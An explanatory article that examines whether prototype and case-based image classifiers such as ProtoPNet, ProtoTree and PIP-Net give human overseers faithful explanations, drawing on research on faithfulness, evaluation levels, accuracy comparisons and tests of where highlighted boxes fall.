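# Do prototype and case-based neural networks give overseers real insight?

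## What case-based models promise an overseer

A case-based neural network classifies a new input by measuring how closely it resembles stored examples, and presents those resemblances as the reason for its answer. Most such networks work on images, such as handwritten digits, photographs of birds, X-rays and mammograms. They interest overseers, the people or teams who are responsible for checking a model's decisions and can reject, correct or stop them. An ordinary image classifier gives an overseer a label and a probability, and a case-based one also shows a picture of an earlier case and marks the parts of the new image that resemble it.

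A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps, whose settings training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. The early steps, called the encoder, turn the input into a list of numbers, called its latent representation, which the later steps use. The latent space is the space of such lists, in which one can measure the distance between any two. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained an encoder that compresses a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit into 40 numbers. People can't read those numbers as they would read the digit, but all the later steps depend on them.

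### Built-in and post-hoc explanation

Most explanations of neural networks are post-hoc. Developers train a model for accuracy alone and then apply a separate method to explain it, such as a heat map of the pixels that most affect the output, or a simpler model fitted to the first one's answers. In a case-based model, the explanation is part of the computation, because the network computes its prediction from the similarity scores it displays.

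The best-known argument for the built-in kind comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin uses "black box" to mean a model that is too complicated for any human to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a black box in every case would be equivalent to the model and make the original unnecessary, while any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation model agrees with the original on 90% of cases, it is wrong on the other 10%, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has little reason to trust any of its explanations.

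Even if an explanatory model matched every output of the original, it could misrepresent how the original works. Models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again mostly rely on age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the available data. An explanatory model could therefore reproduce their predictions with a rule about race that the original never applied. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica wrongly attributed such a rule to COMPAS, a proprietary risk score widely used in US bail and parole decisions. Heat maps show which pixels are relevant but not what the network does with them. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly identical. Post-hoc methods can also contradict one another. *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (Narayanan and Bergen,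 2024) cites a climate study in which several of them gave inconsistent explanations of the same network.

Rudin rejects the usual objection that interpretable models predict less well. She calls a necessary trade-off a myth and reports never having met a high-stakes application that required a full black box. The evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful variables, such as age or number of prior arrests, where simple models often do about as well as complex ones. The evidence for images is weaker. The digit classifier of Li and colleagues reached 99.22% accuracy against 99.23% for a conventional network, but digits are an easy test. In *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), prototype models matched the accuracy of comparable networks without prototypes on bird photographs, but several had to be combined to match some of the best models.

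Rudin also suggested a rule that would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. Under such a rule, which products a company may sell would depend on which models count as interpretable, and someone would have to establish that.

### From nearest neighbours to ProtoPNet

Case-based reasoning means solving a new problem using known solutions to similar past ones. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe two older forms of it in *Interpretable Machine Learning*. A nearest-neighbour classifier, an idea from the 1950s, keeps all the training examples, finds the few closest to the new input and takes a majority vote. This is slow on large collections, and the closest example may be atypical of its class. Prototype methods instead keep a small number of representative points. In learning vector quantization, one of the earliest such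 methods, each training example moves the nearest prototype closer if the two belong to the same class and farther away if they do not.

Neither approach does well on raw images, since two photographs of the same bird can differ in almost every pixel. Li and colleagues therefore moved the comparison into latent space. In their network and those that followed, a prototype is a stored vector that the network compares with each new input. The digit classifier has 15 prototypes. It computes the squared distance ‖z − p‖² between the encoded input z and each prototype p, then scores each class with a weighted sum of these distances. In the simplest version, with one prototype per class and fixed weights, the network chooses the class of the nearest prototype.

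The training objective rewards accuracy, but it also includes two terms that tie the prototypes to the data. One pulls every prototype towards at least one encoded training example, and the other pulls every encoded example towards at least one prototype. A decoder, which reverses the encoder's compression, turns each prototype into an image a person can look at. This worked for digits, but Chen and colleagues report that the decoder failed to produce realistic pictures when applied to natural photographs.

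Their own model, ProtoPNet, has no decoder. Its prototypes represent parts of an image, such as a sparrow's head or wing bars, and a training step called projection replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch of a training image. The user therefore sees a crop from a training photograph, next to a score that measures how close the new image is to it in latent space. Narayanan and Bergen describe ProtoPNet as the standard network of its kind, and its many later variants are called part-prototype networks.

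Chen and colleagues stress that these explanations are "actually used during classification". That is true of the similarity scores, which the network weights and adds up to reach its answer, but not of the crop. The crop is a visual rendering of a vector that humans cannot read, and most doubts about case-based models concern how well the crop represents that vector.

### Faithful, plausible and sufficient

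An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model's computation used, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on keeping these two properties apart. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge takes it for the model's real reasoning. Sufficiency also matters to anyone who wants to predict a model's behaviour. An explanation is sufficient if the facts it states guarantee the prediction for every input that shares them.

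*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example of an explanation that is plausible and faithful but not sufficient. Its model distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins with five prototypes. One image scores 8 on the prototype for a royal penguin's beak, 3 on the one for an emperor's yellow neck patch, and 2 or less on the others. After weighting, the totals are 115 for royal and 47 for emperor, and the model displays the royal beak as its explanation. A birdwatcher would find that plausible. It is also faithful as far as it goes, because the beak contributes 80 of the 115 points. But it is not sufficient to guarantee the prediction. Another image can have the same beak score of 8 and also score 6 and 7 on the two emperor prototypes. The model then predicts emperor, by 137 to 115, even though the royal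 beak explanation fits this image too.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose the prototype everyone calls "royal beak" actually responds to the pebbles behind the bird. The caption would still convince a birdwatcher, even though it would be false. An overseer would find the caption "pebbles" far more useful because it would be faithful, however absurd it looked.

Jacovi and Goldberg write about language systems, but they explicitly address Rudin's position. They consider "inherently interpretable" merely a claim about a method, which someone has to verify before relying on it. They cite the example of attention, a mechanism that assigns weights to the words of an input. Some researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation, until later experiments cast doubt on their faithfulness. Built-in explanations should therefore face the same tests as post-hoc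 ones.

They also rule out two convenient kinds of evidence for faithfulness. People's ratings of an explanation measure only its plausibility, since anyone able to judge its faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not prove faithfulness either. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with it, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

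Rudin's argument holds only partly against this objection. It shows that an approximation of a black box must err somewhere, but not that a built-in explanation avoids error once a designer has cut it down to a handful of pictures. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that a person may not understand the full mapping from image to features, and may only be able to check by eye that the network has picked out a particular feature.

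Probably neither kind can be completely faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expect any interpretation to lose information and so to fail on some inputs, and they propose asking how faithful it is, for which model and on which inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded notion and adds a condition of independence, under which a check counts only if it could have refuted the explanation. A gallery of well-matched bird heads chosen by the developers does not meet that condition.

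### What an overseer has to be able to do

Oversight requires someone to foresee how a model will behave, catch its errors, find their causes and correct them. The EU's AI Act now requires something similar. Developers must design high-risk systems so that humans can oversee them in operation, according to the European Commission's summary on its *Article 14* page. Under the article's text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers should understand a system's capacities and limitations, detect and address anomalies, interpret the output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine. They must also be able to decide when not to use the output, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes. Parts of the act already apply, and it takes full effect in 2028, according to the timeline in the European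 Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing.

Case-based models can give some help with each of these tasks. The number of prototypes is finite, so an auditor can review them all before deployment, although ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species already makes 2,000 pictures. During use, a pair of pictures that clearly do not match is a warning. The pictures may also reveal a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the real task. Rudin recalls a network for chest X-rays that had picked up the word "portable", which marks the type of X-ray machine. A prototype showing that word would immediately reveal the fault, and a developer could then try to remove or replace the prototype. However, Rudin grants that a post-hoc explanation would also have exposed the problem, so the example supports explanations in general more than built-in ones.

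How much of this help an overseer gets depends on the properties above. Predicting behaviour from the displayed cases requires something close to sufficiency. Catching errors requires a faithful display and a person who notices the mismatch. Deleting a bad prototype does not change a prediction that never depended on it. Rudin and colleagues make the fairly modest claim that interpretable models let users decide whether to trust them, and that users may well decide not to.

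### Five levels of evidence

*Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of prototype methods in medical imaging, recommends testing for these concerns by evaluating the methods' explanations at five levels, each with its own question.

| Level | Question, with the survey's wording in quotation marks | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Branch → prediction | Where a prediction also draws on non-prototype information, "how much does it change when the prototype branch is turned off?" | The prototypes are decoration |
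| 2. Region → prototype | "When the highlighted region is removed, does the prototype's similarity decrease"? | The display marks the wrong place |
| 3. Prototype → prediction | "When the prototype is removed, does the prediction change"? | The answer comes from elsewhere |
| 4. Prototype → clinical concept | On inspection by experts, "is it clinically meaningful or just a random pattern?" | The model may rest on a shortcut |
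| 5. Explanation → clinician | Do clinicians who have the explanations "make better decisions than with the predictions alone?" | The explanation does not help its users |

Level 1 concerns only hybrid models, which have a second route to the prediction that bypasses the prototypes. Levels 2 and 3 test faithfulness. Passing one level does not guarantee passing the next. For example, a prototype can respond to exactly the region displayed and still have no influence on the diagnosis.

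Very little published work meets this standard. Le and colleagues included 486 studies and analysed 101 core papers in detail. Only 26 of the 101 offer explicit explanations, 20 by image parts and six by whole cases. In the other 75, the prototypes remain internal or disappear after training, so a model called "prototype-based" may not offer an explanation. Only four of the 26 test whether their explanations are faithful. One does so at level 2, by altering the pixels that a heat map had marked as unimportant and checking whether the similarity held. The other three test at level 3, for example by switching prototypes off and checking how the prediction changes. No paper covers both levels, let alone all five, and only two of the 26 test their explanations on people.

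The remaining papers mostly show a few hand-picked images, score the prototypes themselves, or measure how far the heat maps overlap with lesions marked by experts. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, this overlap is evidence of plausibility. The survey's core sample favours new designs over routine applications, so the counts reflect what the inventors of these models test and are weak evidence about hospital practice. Still, the inventors have full access to their models and are better placed than most to run such tests.

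The levels suggest where an overseer might begin and where to go further. The natural start is level 2, which checks whether the highlighted region is what the model compared. Even if it is, someone still has to find out what a high similarity score means, because two patches can lie close together in latent space for reasons no viewer would guess. At level 4, experts judge the prototype, but not its match with the new image.

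Level 3 also needs a supplement. Removing the royal beak from the penguin model lowers the royal total from 115 to 35, below the emperor's 47, so the prediction changes and the prototype passes, even though the beak score alone did not settle the decision. A separate, stricter check tests whether the displayed cases settle it on their own.

Level 5 combines two questions that need separate studies: whether people can tell from the explanation what the model will do, and whether they become better at rejecting its wrong answers while accepting its right ones. People's decisions can improve on average simply because they defer more often to a model that is usually right, which is hardly supervision. The five levels also don't cover repair. An overseer who has found a bad prototype needs to know whether removing it fixes the fault and what else in the model changes as a result.

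## How a prototype network reaches and displays a decision

To run these checks, an overseer has to know which step produces the scores and which produces the pictures. ProtoPNet is the best model for learning this, since most later part-prototype networks change only one or two of its steps. Chen and colleagues developed it mainly on CUB, a standard dataset with about 60 photographs of each of 200 bird species.

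### From photograph to class score

The encoder comes from an image classifier, such as a ResNet or a DenseNet, already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs. It turns a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a grid of 7 × 7 cells, called latent patches. Each latent patch holds a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with 128 numbers per list in the ProtoPNet that Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) trained for *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*. Each patch corresponds by position to a square of 32 × 32 pixels in the photograph, but its numbers may also depend on pixels outside that square.

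A prototype is a list of the same length. ProtoPNet compares each of its 2,000 prototypes, ten per species, with all 49 latent patches. For each pair it subtracts one list from the other, entry by entry, squares the differences and adds them up. The result is the squared distance, d², which the network converts into a similarity score:

score = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here log is the natural logarithm, and ε is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero when a patch matches a prototype exactly. With ε = 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.21. The score falls towards zero, but never below it, as the distance grows. Each tenfold increase in d² between 0.001 and 0.1 lowers the score by about 2.2.

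For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores. A beak therefore scores the same wherever its patch is in the grid, and one good match counts as much as several.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow. A prototype of that species' head scores 3.954, and a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head scores 1.447. With ε = 0.0001, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.019 and 0.308. The second squared distance is about 16 times the first, but the second score is still more than a third of the first. The scores therefore rank the matches correctly but are not percentages of likeness.

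The last layer turns the scores into a total for each species. At the start of training, every prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for all others. If the network had only the two sparrow prototypes, the totals would be:

- clay-coloured sparrow: 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23
- Brewer's sparrow: 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53

A standard formula called softmax then converts the totals into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each total and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Here, this gives the clay-coloured sparrow a probability of about 98%.

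In the full network, a species' total is the sum of its own ten scores minus half the sum of the other 1,990. With these starting weights, the subtraction doesn't affect which species wins. If S is the sum of all 2,000 scores and Sₖ is the sum for species k, the total is Sₖ − 0.5(S − Sₖ), which equals 1.5Sₖ − 0.5S. The last term is the same for every species, so the subtraction only makes the gaps between species 1.5 times as wide. Once training has given different prototypes different weights, the subtraction can affect which species wins.

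### How training ties prototypes to photographs

Training has three stages, which developers can repeat in a cycle. The first adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together and leaves the last layer's weights alone. Its objective combines the usual penalty for wrong classifications with two further costs:

- The cluster cost is the squared distance between a training image's closest latent patch and the closest prototype of the correct species, averaged over all training images. Reducing it pulls each image towards at least one prototype of its own species.
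- The separation cost is the same quantity measured to the closest prototype of any other species, with a minus sign. Reducing it pushes the image away from those prototypes.

If the sparrow photograph were a training image and the two head prototypes were the only ones, it would contribute 0.019 to the first cost and −0.308 to the second. People label each photograph with its species but don't mark where the head or the wing is, and they provide no other input.

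The cluster cost is low as soon as one patch lies near one prototype, so a species' ten prototypes need not represent ten different parts. Among the 2,000 prototypes in their network, Nauta and colleagues found 63 identical pairs and 93 nearly identical pairs from the same species. When two prototypes are identical, the network counts one resemblance twice, and a reader may mistake it for two separate reasons.

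The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch from the training photographs of its own species. CUB provides roughly 1,500 such patches per species.

Overwriting a prototype changes its scores and might change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that limits the damage for a photograph the network classified correctly before projection. The theorem makes several assumptions:

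- Each prototype moves only a short way compared with its distance from the photograph's nearest latent patch, and that patch is still the nearest after the move.
- The photograph has patches reasonably close to all the prototypes of its own class.
- Every class has the same number of prototypes, m.
- A prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the others.

Under these conditions, the correct class loses at most Δ = m log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)) points, and no other class gains more than Δ. The number δ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the prototypes may move. If the correct class was ahead by at least 2Δ, the prediction stays the same.

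The theorem covers only extremely confident predictions, though Chen and colleagues describe them as made "with some confidence". The product (1 + δ)(2 − δ) is always greater than 2, so with ten prototypes per class, the lead must exceed 20 × log 2, or about 13.9 points. Under softmax, that lead makes the winning class more than a million times as probable as the runner-up. Less certain predictions may well survive projection too, but the theorem does not cover them. The assumption about weights is less of a problem, since equal weights of −0.5 produce the same ranking as zeros. The theorem also concerns only the predicted label, so the individual scores, and therefore the explanation, can change while the label stays the same.

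In the third stage, the encoder and prototypes stay fixed while training adjusts the last layer's weights. A penalty pushes the weights between each prototype and species other than its own towards zero, so that explanations don't take the form "it is species A because it does not look like species B". This does not always work. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, could not get these weights to shrink as intended from a starting value of −0.5, so they started them at zero instead. Their bird model still ended up with about one negative weight for every four positive ones.

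Chen and colleagues noticed that some prototypes show background. The training patches nearest to such a prototype usually come from a mixture of species, so a program can find and delete these prototypes. When Schlinge and colleagues did this, they removed about 108 of 2,000 prototypes, and accuracy fell from 70.2% to 69.1%. They conclude that the background prototypes contributed to the predictions, but the drop is smaller than the variation between their training runs.

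### From scores to pictures

ProtoPNet presents its reasoning as a scoring sheet for each species. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, one row of that species' sheet pairs the bird's head with a stored woodpecker head (similarity score 6.499), and another pairs its wing with a stored wing (4.392). The network multiplies each score by its weight and adds the products to get the species' total.

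The software makes a heat map for each row from the prototype's 49 scores. It stretches the 7 × 7 grid to the size of the photograph and fills in the values between grid points by cubic interpolation, which fits smooth curves through the scores. The heat map has 50,176 pixels but no more information than the 49 scores. Its soft outlines come from the interpolation, so the network has not traced a head even if they seem to follow the shape of one.

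The software then finds the 5% of pixels with the highest values, an area of about two and a half grid cells, and draws the smallest rectangle that encloses them. It makes the picture of the prototype in the same way, from the training photograph that supplied the latent patch. The locations of both "this" and "that" in "this looks like that" are therefore estimates, and *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) warns that a score may depend on the whole image.

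The 5% threshold is relative to each map, so every prototype gets a rectangle in every photograph. A woodpecker-head prototype would get one even in a photograph of an empty branch. Only the score shows whether the match is good, so an interface that displays the rectangles without the scores leaves out the more important information.

### Accuracy beside ordinary networks

Chen and colleagues trained six encoders, each with and without prototypes, on CUB photographs cropped to the bird. The table gives the percentage of test photographs that each network classified correctly, averaged over three runs.

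| Encoder | With prototypes (ProtoPNet) | Without prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

Prototypes raised the accuracy of both VGG networks and lowered that of the other four by 0.3 to 3.5 points. On uncropped photographs, three single ProtoPNets scored between 72.7% and 75.7%. Adding the class totals of three networks raised accuracy to 80.8% on uncropped photographs and 84.8% on cropped ones, but tripled the number of prototypes to 6,000. On Stanford Cars, which has photographs of 196 car models, single ProtoPNets came within 3 points of their ordinary counterparts, and a combination of three reached 91.4%. Wang (2023) later reported 93.8% for three networks of a newer design, ST-ProtoPNet.

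Other researchers have had trouble matching these figures. Nauta and colleagues followed the original procedure with DenseNet-121 and got 78.3% instead of 80.2%, but did not find out why. Xu-Darme, Chihani and colleagues (2023) used the published code and default settings and got 75.1% with VGG-19, compared with the original 78.0%. With a ResNet-50 encoder, their ProtoPNet reached only 71.4% on cars. Schlinge and colleagues got an even lower 70.2% on birds, but they changed the training procedure and expected to lose accuracy.

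Tuning probably explains much of this. Moffett, Willard and colleagues, in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, describe ProtoPNet as very sensitive to its training settings. They reduced this sensitivity by using the angle between the two lists of numbers instead of the distance. In *This Looks Better than That*, Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024) combined that change with a systematic search for good settings, which gave the original design the best accuracy on birds of any part-prototype model at the time. An organisation that trains its own ProtoPNet should therefore measure its accuracy rather than rely on published figures.

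Until recently, part-prototype models did poorly on ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes of everyday things. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) largely closes the gap with ordinary networks. It leaves a trained encoder unchanged, groups the latent patches the encoder produces around a fixed set of prototypes, and trains only a new last layer. With a ResNet-50 encoder, the model reaches 77.9% accuracy on ImageNet, against 80.9% for the ordinary network. With the larger ConvNeXt-Large, it reaches 82.9%, against 84.1%.

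The method also works with vision transformers, a newer type of encoder in which every patch of an image exchanges information with all the others. On ImageNet, the ViT-B/16 transformer scores 80.1% with prototypes and 80.7% without. The smaller DeiT-Small scores 86.9% on birds either way, and on cars it scores 91.0% with prototypes and 89.9% without. ProtoViT, an earlier prototype model that also uses DeiT-Small, reached 85.4% on birds and 91.8% on cars. Lost accuracy is therefore no longer a strong reason to reject prototypes in image classification.

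However, high accuracy may require more prototypes than anyone would read. With a ConvNeXt-Tiny encoder, ProtoQuant classifies bird species with 87.8% accuracy when each species can draw on the whole set of prototypes. Limiting each species to its ten most heavily weighted prototypes reduced accuracy to 67.2%, and further training with that limit raised it to 86.1%. A model can therefore give short explanations and remain nearly as accurate, but only if developers train it to do so.

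### What later designs change for the reader

*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) introduced ProtoTree, which replaces the very long sum in a ProtoPNet explanation with a decision tree. Each branching point has one prototype. An image goes right if it contains the prototype's part and left if it doesn't. On one path, an image with a red chest and a black wing but no black stripe near the eye ends at "scarlet tanager". For 200 species, the pruned tree has about 200 prototypes, and an average image passes only eight of them. A reader can print out the whole model and trace a mistake to a particular branching point.

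During training, every image goes down both branches, with a weight of e^(−d) on the right-hand one, where d is the distance from the prototype to the nearest latent patch. At the two distances in the sparrow example, those weights would be 87% and 57%. Developers can convert the trained tree to yes-or-no decisions without losing accuracy, but a "yes" may then stand for a close match or a marginal one. A "no" is harder to check, because there is no matching region to look at. Xu-Darme and colleagues got 83.1% accuracy on uncropped bird images with a single tree. The inventors needed five trees to compete with the best networks, so the reader has five paths to follow.

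ProtoPool shortens the list of prototypes by letting classes share them. Each class has a fixed number of slots, and training gradually determines which prototype fills each slot. A shared prototype tends to represent a general feature, such as a type of beak, so it gives less information about any one species. ProtoPool also calculates similarity differently, as the highest value in the grid minus the average, so the score measures how much the best patch stands out from the rest of the photograph. A texture that covers the whole image would score low even if it matched the prototype closely.

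PIP-Net treats each entry in a latent patch as the score of one prototype, instead of storing prototypes separately, and softmax pushes every patch towards a single prototype. Nauta (2023), in *PIP-Net*, explains the motive with clip-art scenes in which two children are happy if there is a sun or a dog. A readable model would have one prototype for the sun and another for the dog. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree encourage all images of a class to share the same prototypes, so they might combine the sun and the dog in one prototype. PIP-Net instead learns to assign two altered copies of the same patch to the same prototype.

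PIP-Net's last layer has no negative weights, so its explanations list reasons for each class but none against it. PIP-Net also has no projection step, so its example pictures show patches that score highly on a prototype rather than the prototype itself.

Schlinge and colleagues trained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net with the same type of encoder and counted the prototypes active in an average photograph. They counted a prototype as active if its score was more than a tenth of the highest prototype score in that photograph.

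| Model | Prototypes in use (birds) | Active per photograph | Accuracy (birds) | Prototypes in use (cars) | Active per photograph | Accuracy (cars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 1,348 | 70.2% | 1,960 | 1,198 | 82.6% |
| ProtoPool | 205 | 168 | 67.3% | 201 | 170 | 83.3% |
| PIP-Net | 858 | 68 | 74.0% | 514 | 69 | 85.8% |

ProtoPool has the fewest prototypes, so an auditor who reviews the whole set before deployment would prefer it, but most of them are active in any given photograph. PIP-Net has more prototypes but uses far fewer at a time, so a clinician who reads one explanation at a time would prefer it. Even 68 prototypes are too many to display, and Schlinge and colleagues assess only the five most active because users normally see no more than a few.

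Some designs change what each comparison involves. A ProtoPNet prototype is rigid, but *Deformable ProtoPNet* (Donnelly, Barnett and Chen, 2022) builds each prototype from several smaller parts whose arrangement can shift with the bird's posture. The reader can then compare several small regions and see which ones match. LucidPPN processes colour separately from shape and texture, so its explanation can show whether the match came from colour or from shape and texture.

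Other models compare whole examples, as ProtoAttend and the digit classifier described earlier do with full images. The simplest version is a nearest-neighbour vote in latent space. The reader sees the entire case, so no part has to be located. But a radiologist shown two complete X-rays cannot tell whether the network matched the lesion, the patient's build or the exposure. It also matters whether the vote determines the prediction. Le and colleagues' survey excludes systems that only search a trained encoder's outputs for similar cases, because those cases play no part in training.

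A similar distinction applies to prototypes of parts, which can be built into a classifier or extracted from a finished one. *OPAL* (2026) describes two recent methods that extract prototypes without changing the classifier's predictions. One method, EPIC, applies a reversible transformation to the classifier's last internal layer. These explanations look much like ProtoPNet's but are post-hoc, so an auditor should ask which kind a supplier is offering.

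### Which steps a person can read

In ProtoPNet, the last steps are the easiest to follow. Anyone can check the weighted sum with a calculator, although it has 2,000 terms for each species. Converting a distance into a score and choosing the highest of 49 scores are just as easy to follow. An auditor with access to the model can also confirm that a prototype is identical to a latent patch of a training photograph.

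A person can only partly interpret the distance. They can redo the 128 subtractions and confirm that d² is 0.019, but nothing identifies any of the 128 numbers as a feature such as beak length or crown colour. The heat maps and crops are easy to look at, but the network does not use them to make its prediction.

Overseers cannot interpret the encoder, which determines which patches lie close together. It is the same kind of deep network that Rudin calls a black box, with a few layers added. If it gave a beak and a twig almost the same 128 numbers, the network would score the twig as a beak, and an auditor who checked every later step would find no mistake in the arithmetic.

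## Check whether the highlighted region is what the model compared

When ProtoPNet draws a box around a woodpecker's head and prints a similarity score beside it, the score did not necessarily come from the pixels in the box, though readers naturally assume it did. The software draws the box from the enlarged 7 × 7 grid without tracing any score back to the pixels. *OPAL*, a prototype model from August 2026, still marks its evidence with coloured boxes at the highest-scoring positions.

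### How the box and the source come apart

The receptive field of a latent patch is the set of pixels that can affect its values. In a convolutional encoder, such as a ResNet or a VGG, each layer computes every output cell from a small neighbourhood in the previous layer, often 3 × 3 cells. After two such layers a cell depends on 5 × 5 pixels, after three on 7 × 7, and the field grows faster once a layer shrinks the grid. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) reports that in most encoders used for part-prototype networks, the average latent patch depends on 100% of the image. The lowest figure is about 70%, for VGG-19, while the highlighted box marks only the hottest 5%.

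In *Keep the Faith*, Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) construct a tiny network in which the box and the source do not overlap at all. Its input has 3 × 3 pixels, all 0 except the top-left one, which is 1. The first layer moves every value one cell down and one to the right, so the 1 lands in the centre. The second layer repeats the shift and keeps only the four corner cells, leaving a 2 × 2 grid with a 1 at the bottom right.

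If we add a prototype whose only number is 1, ProtoPNet's formula with ε = 0.0001 gives the bottom-right cell a score of 9.21 and the other three cells 0.69. The display would put its box in the bottom-right corner of the image. But changing the bottom-right pixel to any value leaves the score at 9.21, while changing the top-left pixel to 0 lowers it to 0.69.

Nobody would train an encoder to do this, and the example proves only that the design allows it. A receptive field also shows which pixels could matter, not how much each one does. Experiments are needed to measure how far the boxes miss in practice.

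### Change the pixels outside the box

If a prototype's score depends only on the highlighted region, changing pixels outside that region should not change the score. Sacha, Jura and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023), using four networks trained on the CUB bird dataset. For each test photograph, they took the prototype with the highest score and drew a box around the 10% of pixels where its activation was strongest. They then used a search program to alter only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps that each aimed to lower that prototype's score.

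| Model | Fall in score | Shift of box | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5% | 70.4% |

The shift is the percentage of the old and new boxes' combined area that lies in only one of them. TesNet, a variant of ProtoPNet, projects latent patches onto prototypes instead of measuring distances, which Sacha and colleagues think explains its steadier scores. ProtoPNet did worse on cars than on birds, with a 28.4% fall in score and a 35.3% shift.

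The fall in score is the clearest evidence in the table. Even a network with perfect boxes could lose accuracy in this test, because the pixels outside one prototype's box include regions that other prototypes may legitimately use. The test also searches for the most damaging changes, which ordinary photographs will rarely contain.

Janusz and colleagues later ran the benchmark on newer models, and their results show why one number is not enough. InfoDisent's score fell by only 0.1% and its box hardly moved, but its accuracy dropped from 83.7% to 67.2%. The transformer version of ProtoQuant kept both its score and its accuracy, but its box shifted by 20%, which the researchers attribute to inaccurate methods of drawing boxes. ProtoViT's score fell by just 2.9%, but a score can withstand small changes outside the box even if it depends little on the pixels inside it.

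### Remove the pixels inside it

Xu-Darme and colleagues, in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, removed the pixels that a map marks as most important and measured how much of the score remained. They compared the enlarged heat map with two methods that do trace the score through the network:

- Prototype relevance propagation (PRP) starts from the score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, until it reaches the pixels.
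- SmoothGrads measures how strongly the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel, and averages the result over ten noisy copies of the image.

They blacked out up to 2% of each test photograph, starting with the most important pixels. The table shows the average share of the score that remained for models with a ResNet-50 encoder, where a lower share means a better map.

| Model and images | Enlarged map | PRP | SmoothGrads | Random map |
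|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, birds | 71% | 61% | 66% | 93% |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 88% | 68% | 71% | 94% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 95% | 65% | 82% | 98% |
| ProtoTree, cars | 91% | 71% | 84% | 97% |

On bird images, ProtoPNet's map is imprecise but informative, while ProtoTree's is barely better than chance. With the enlarged map, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes appeared to show background, meaning that less than 5% of the crop overlapped the bird, compared with 0.5% under PRP. An auditor who trusted the boxes might have wrongly deleted a third of the prototypes. The criterion is lenient, since a crop with 6% bird in it passes. Some prototypes probably do show background. In a ProtoPNet with a VGG-19 encoder, 10.0% of prototypes still failed under PRP, compared with 15.4% under the enlarged map.

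The same experiments also make large receptive fields less worrying. For ProtoPNet prototypes with a ResNet-50 encoder, blacking out the pixels PRP ranked highest, less than 2% of the training photograph, removed 80% of the score. For ProtoTree, and for ProtoPNet with VGG-19, the same drop required blacking out about 7%. A small group of pixels can therefore account for most of a score that formally depends on the whole image, although blacked-out pixels are unnatural and may disturb the encoder.

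PRP is sometimes worse than the enlarged map. Carmichael and colleagues started from random pixels and restored the photograph's own pixels in the order of importance each map gave them. Averaged over the restoration, a shortened ResNet-18 regained 95% of its score with PRP's order and 88% with the enlarged map's. A shortened ResNet-50 regained 34% with PRP's order and 42% with the enlarged map's.

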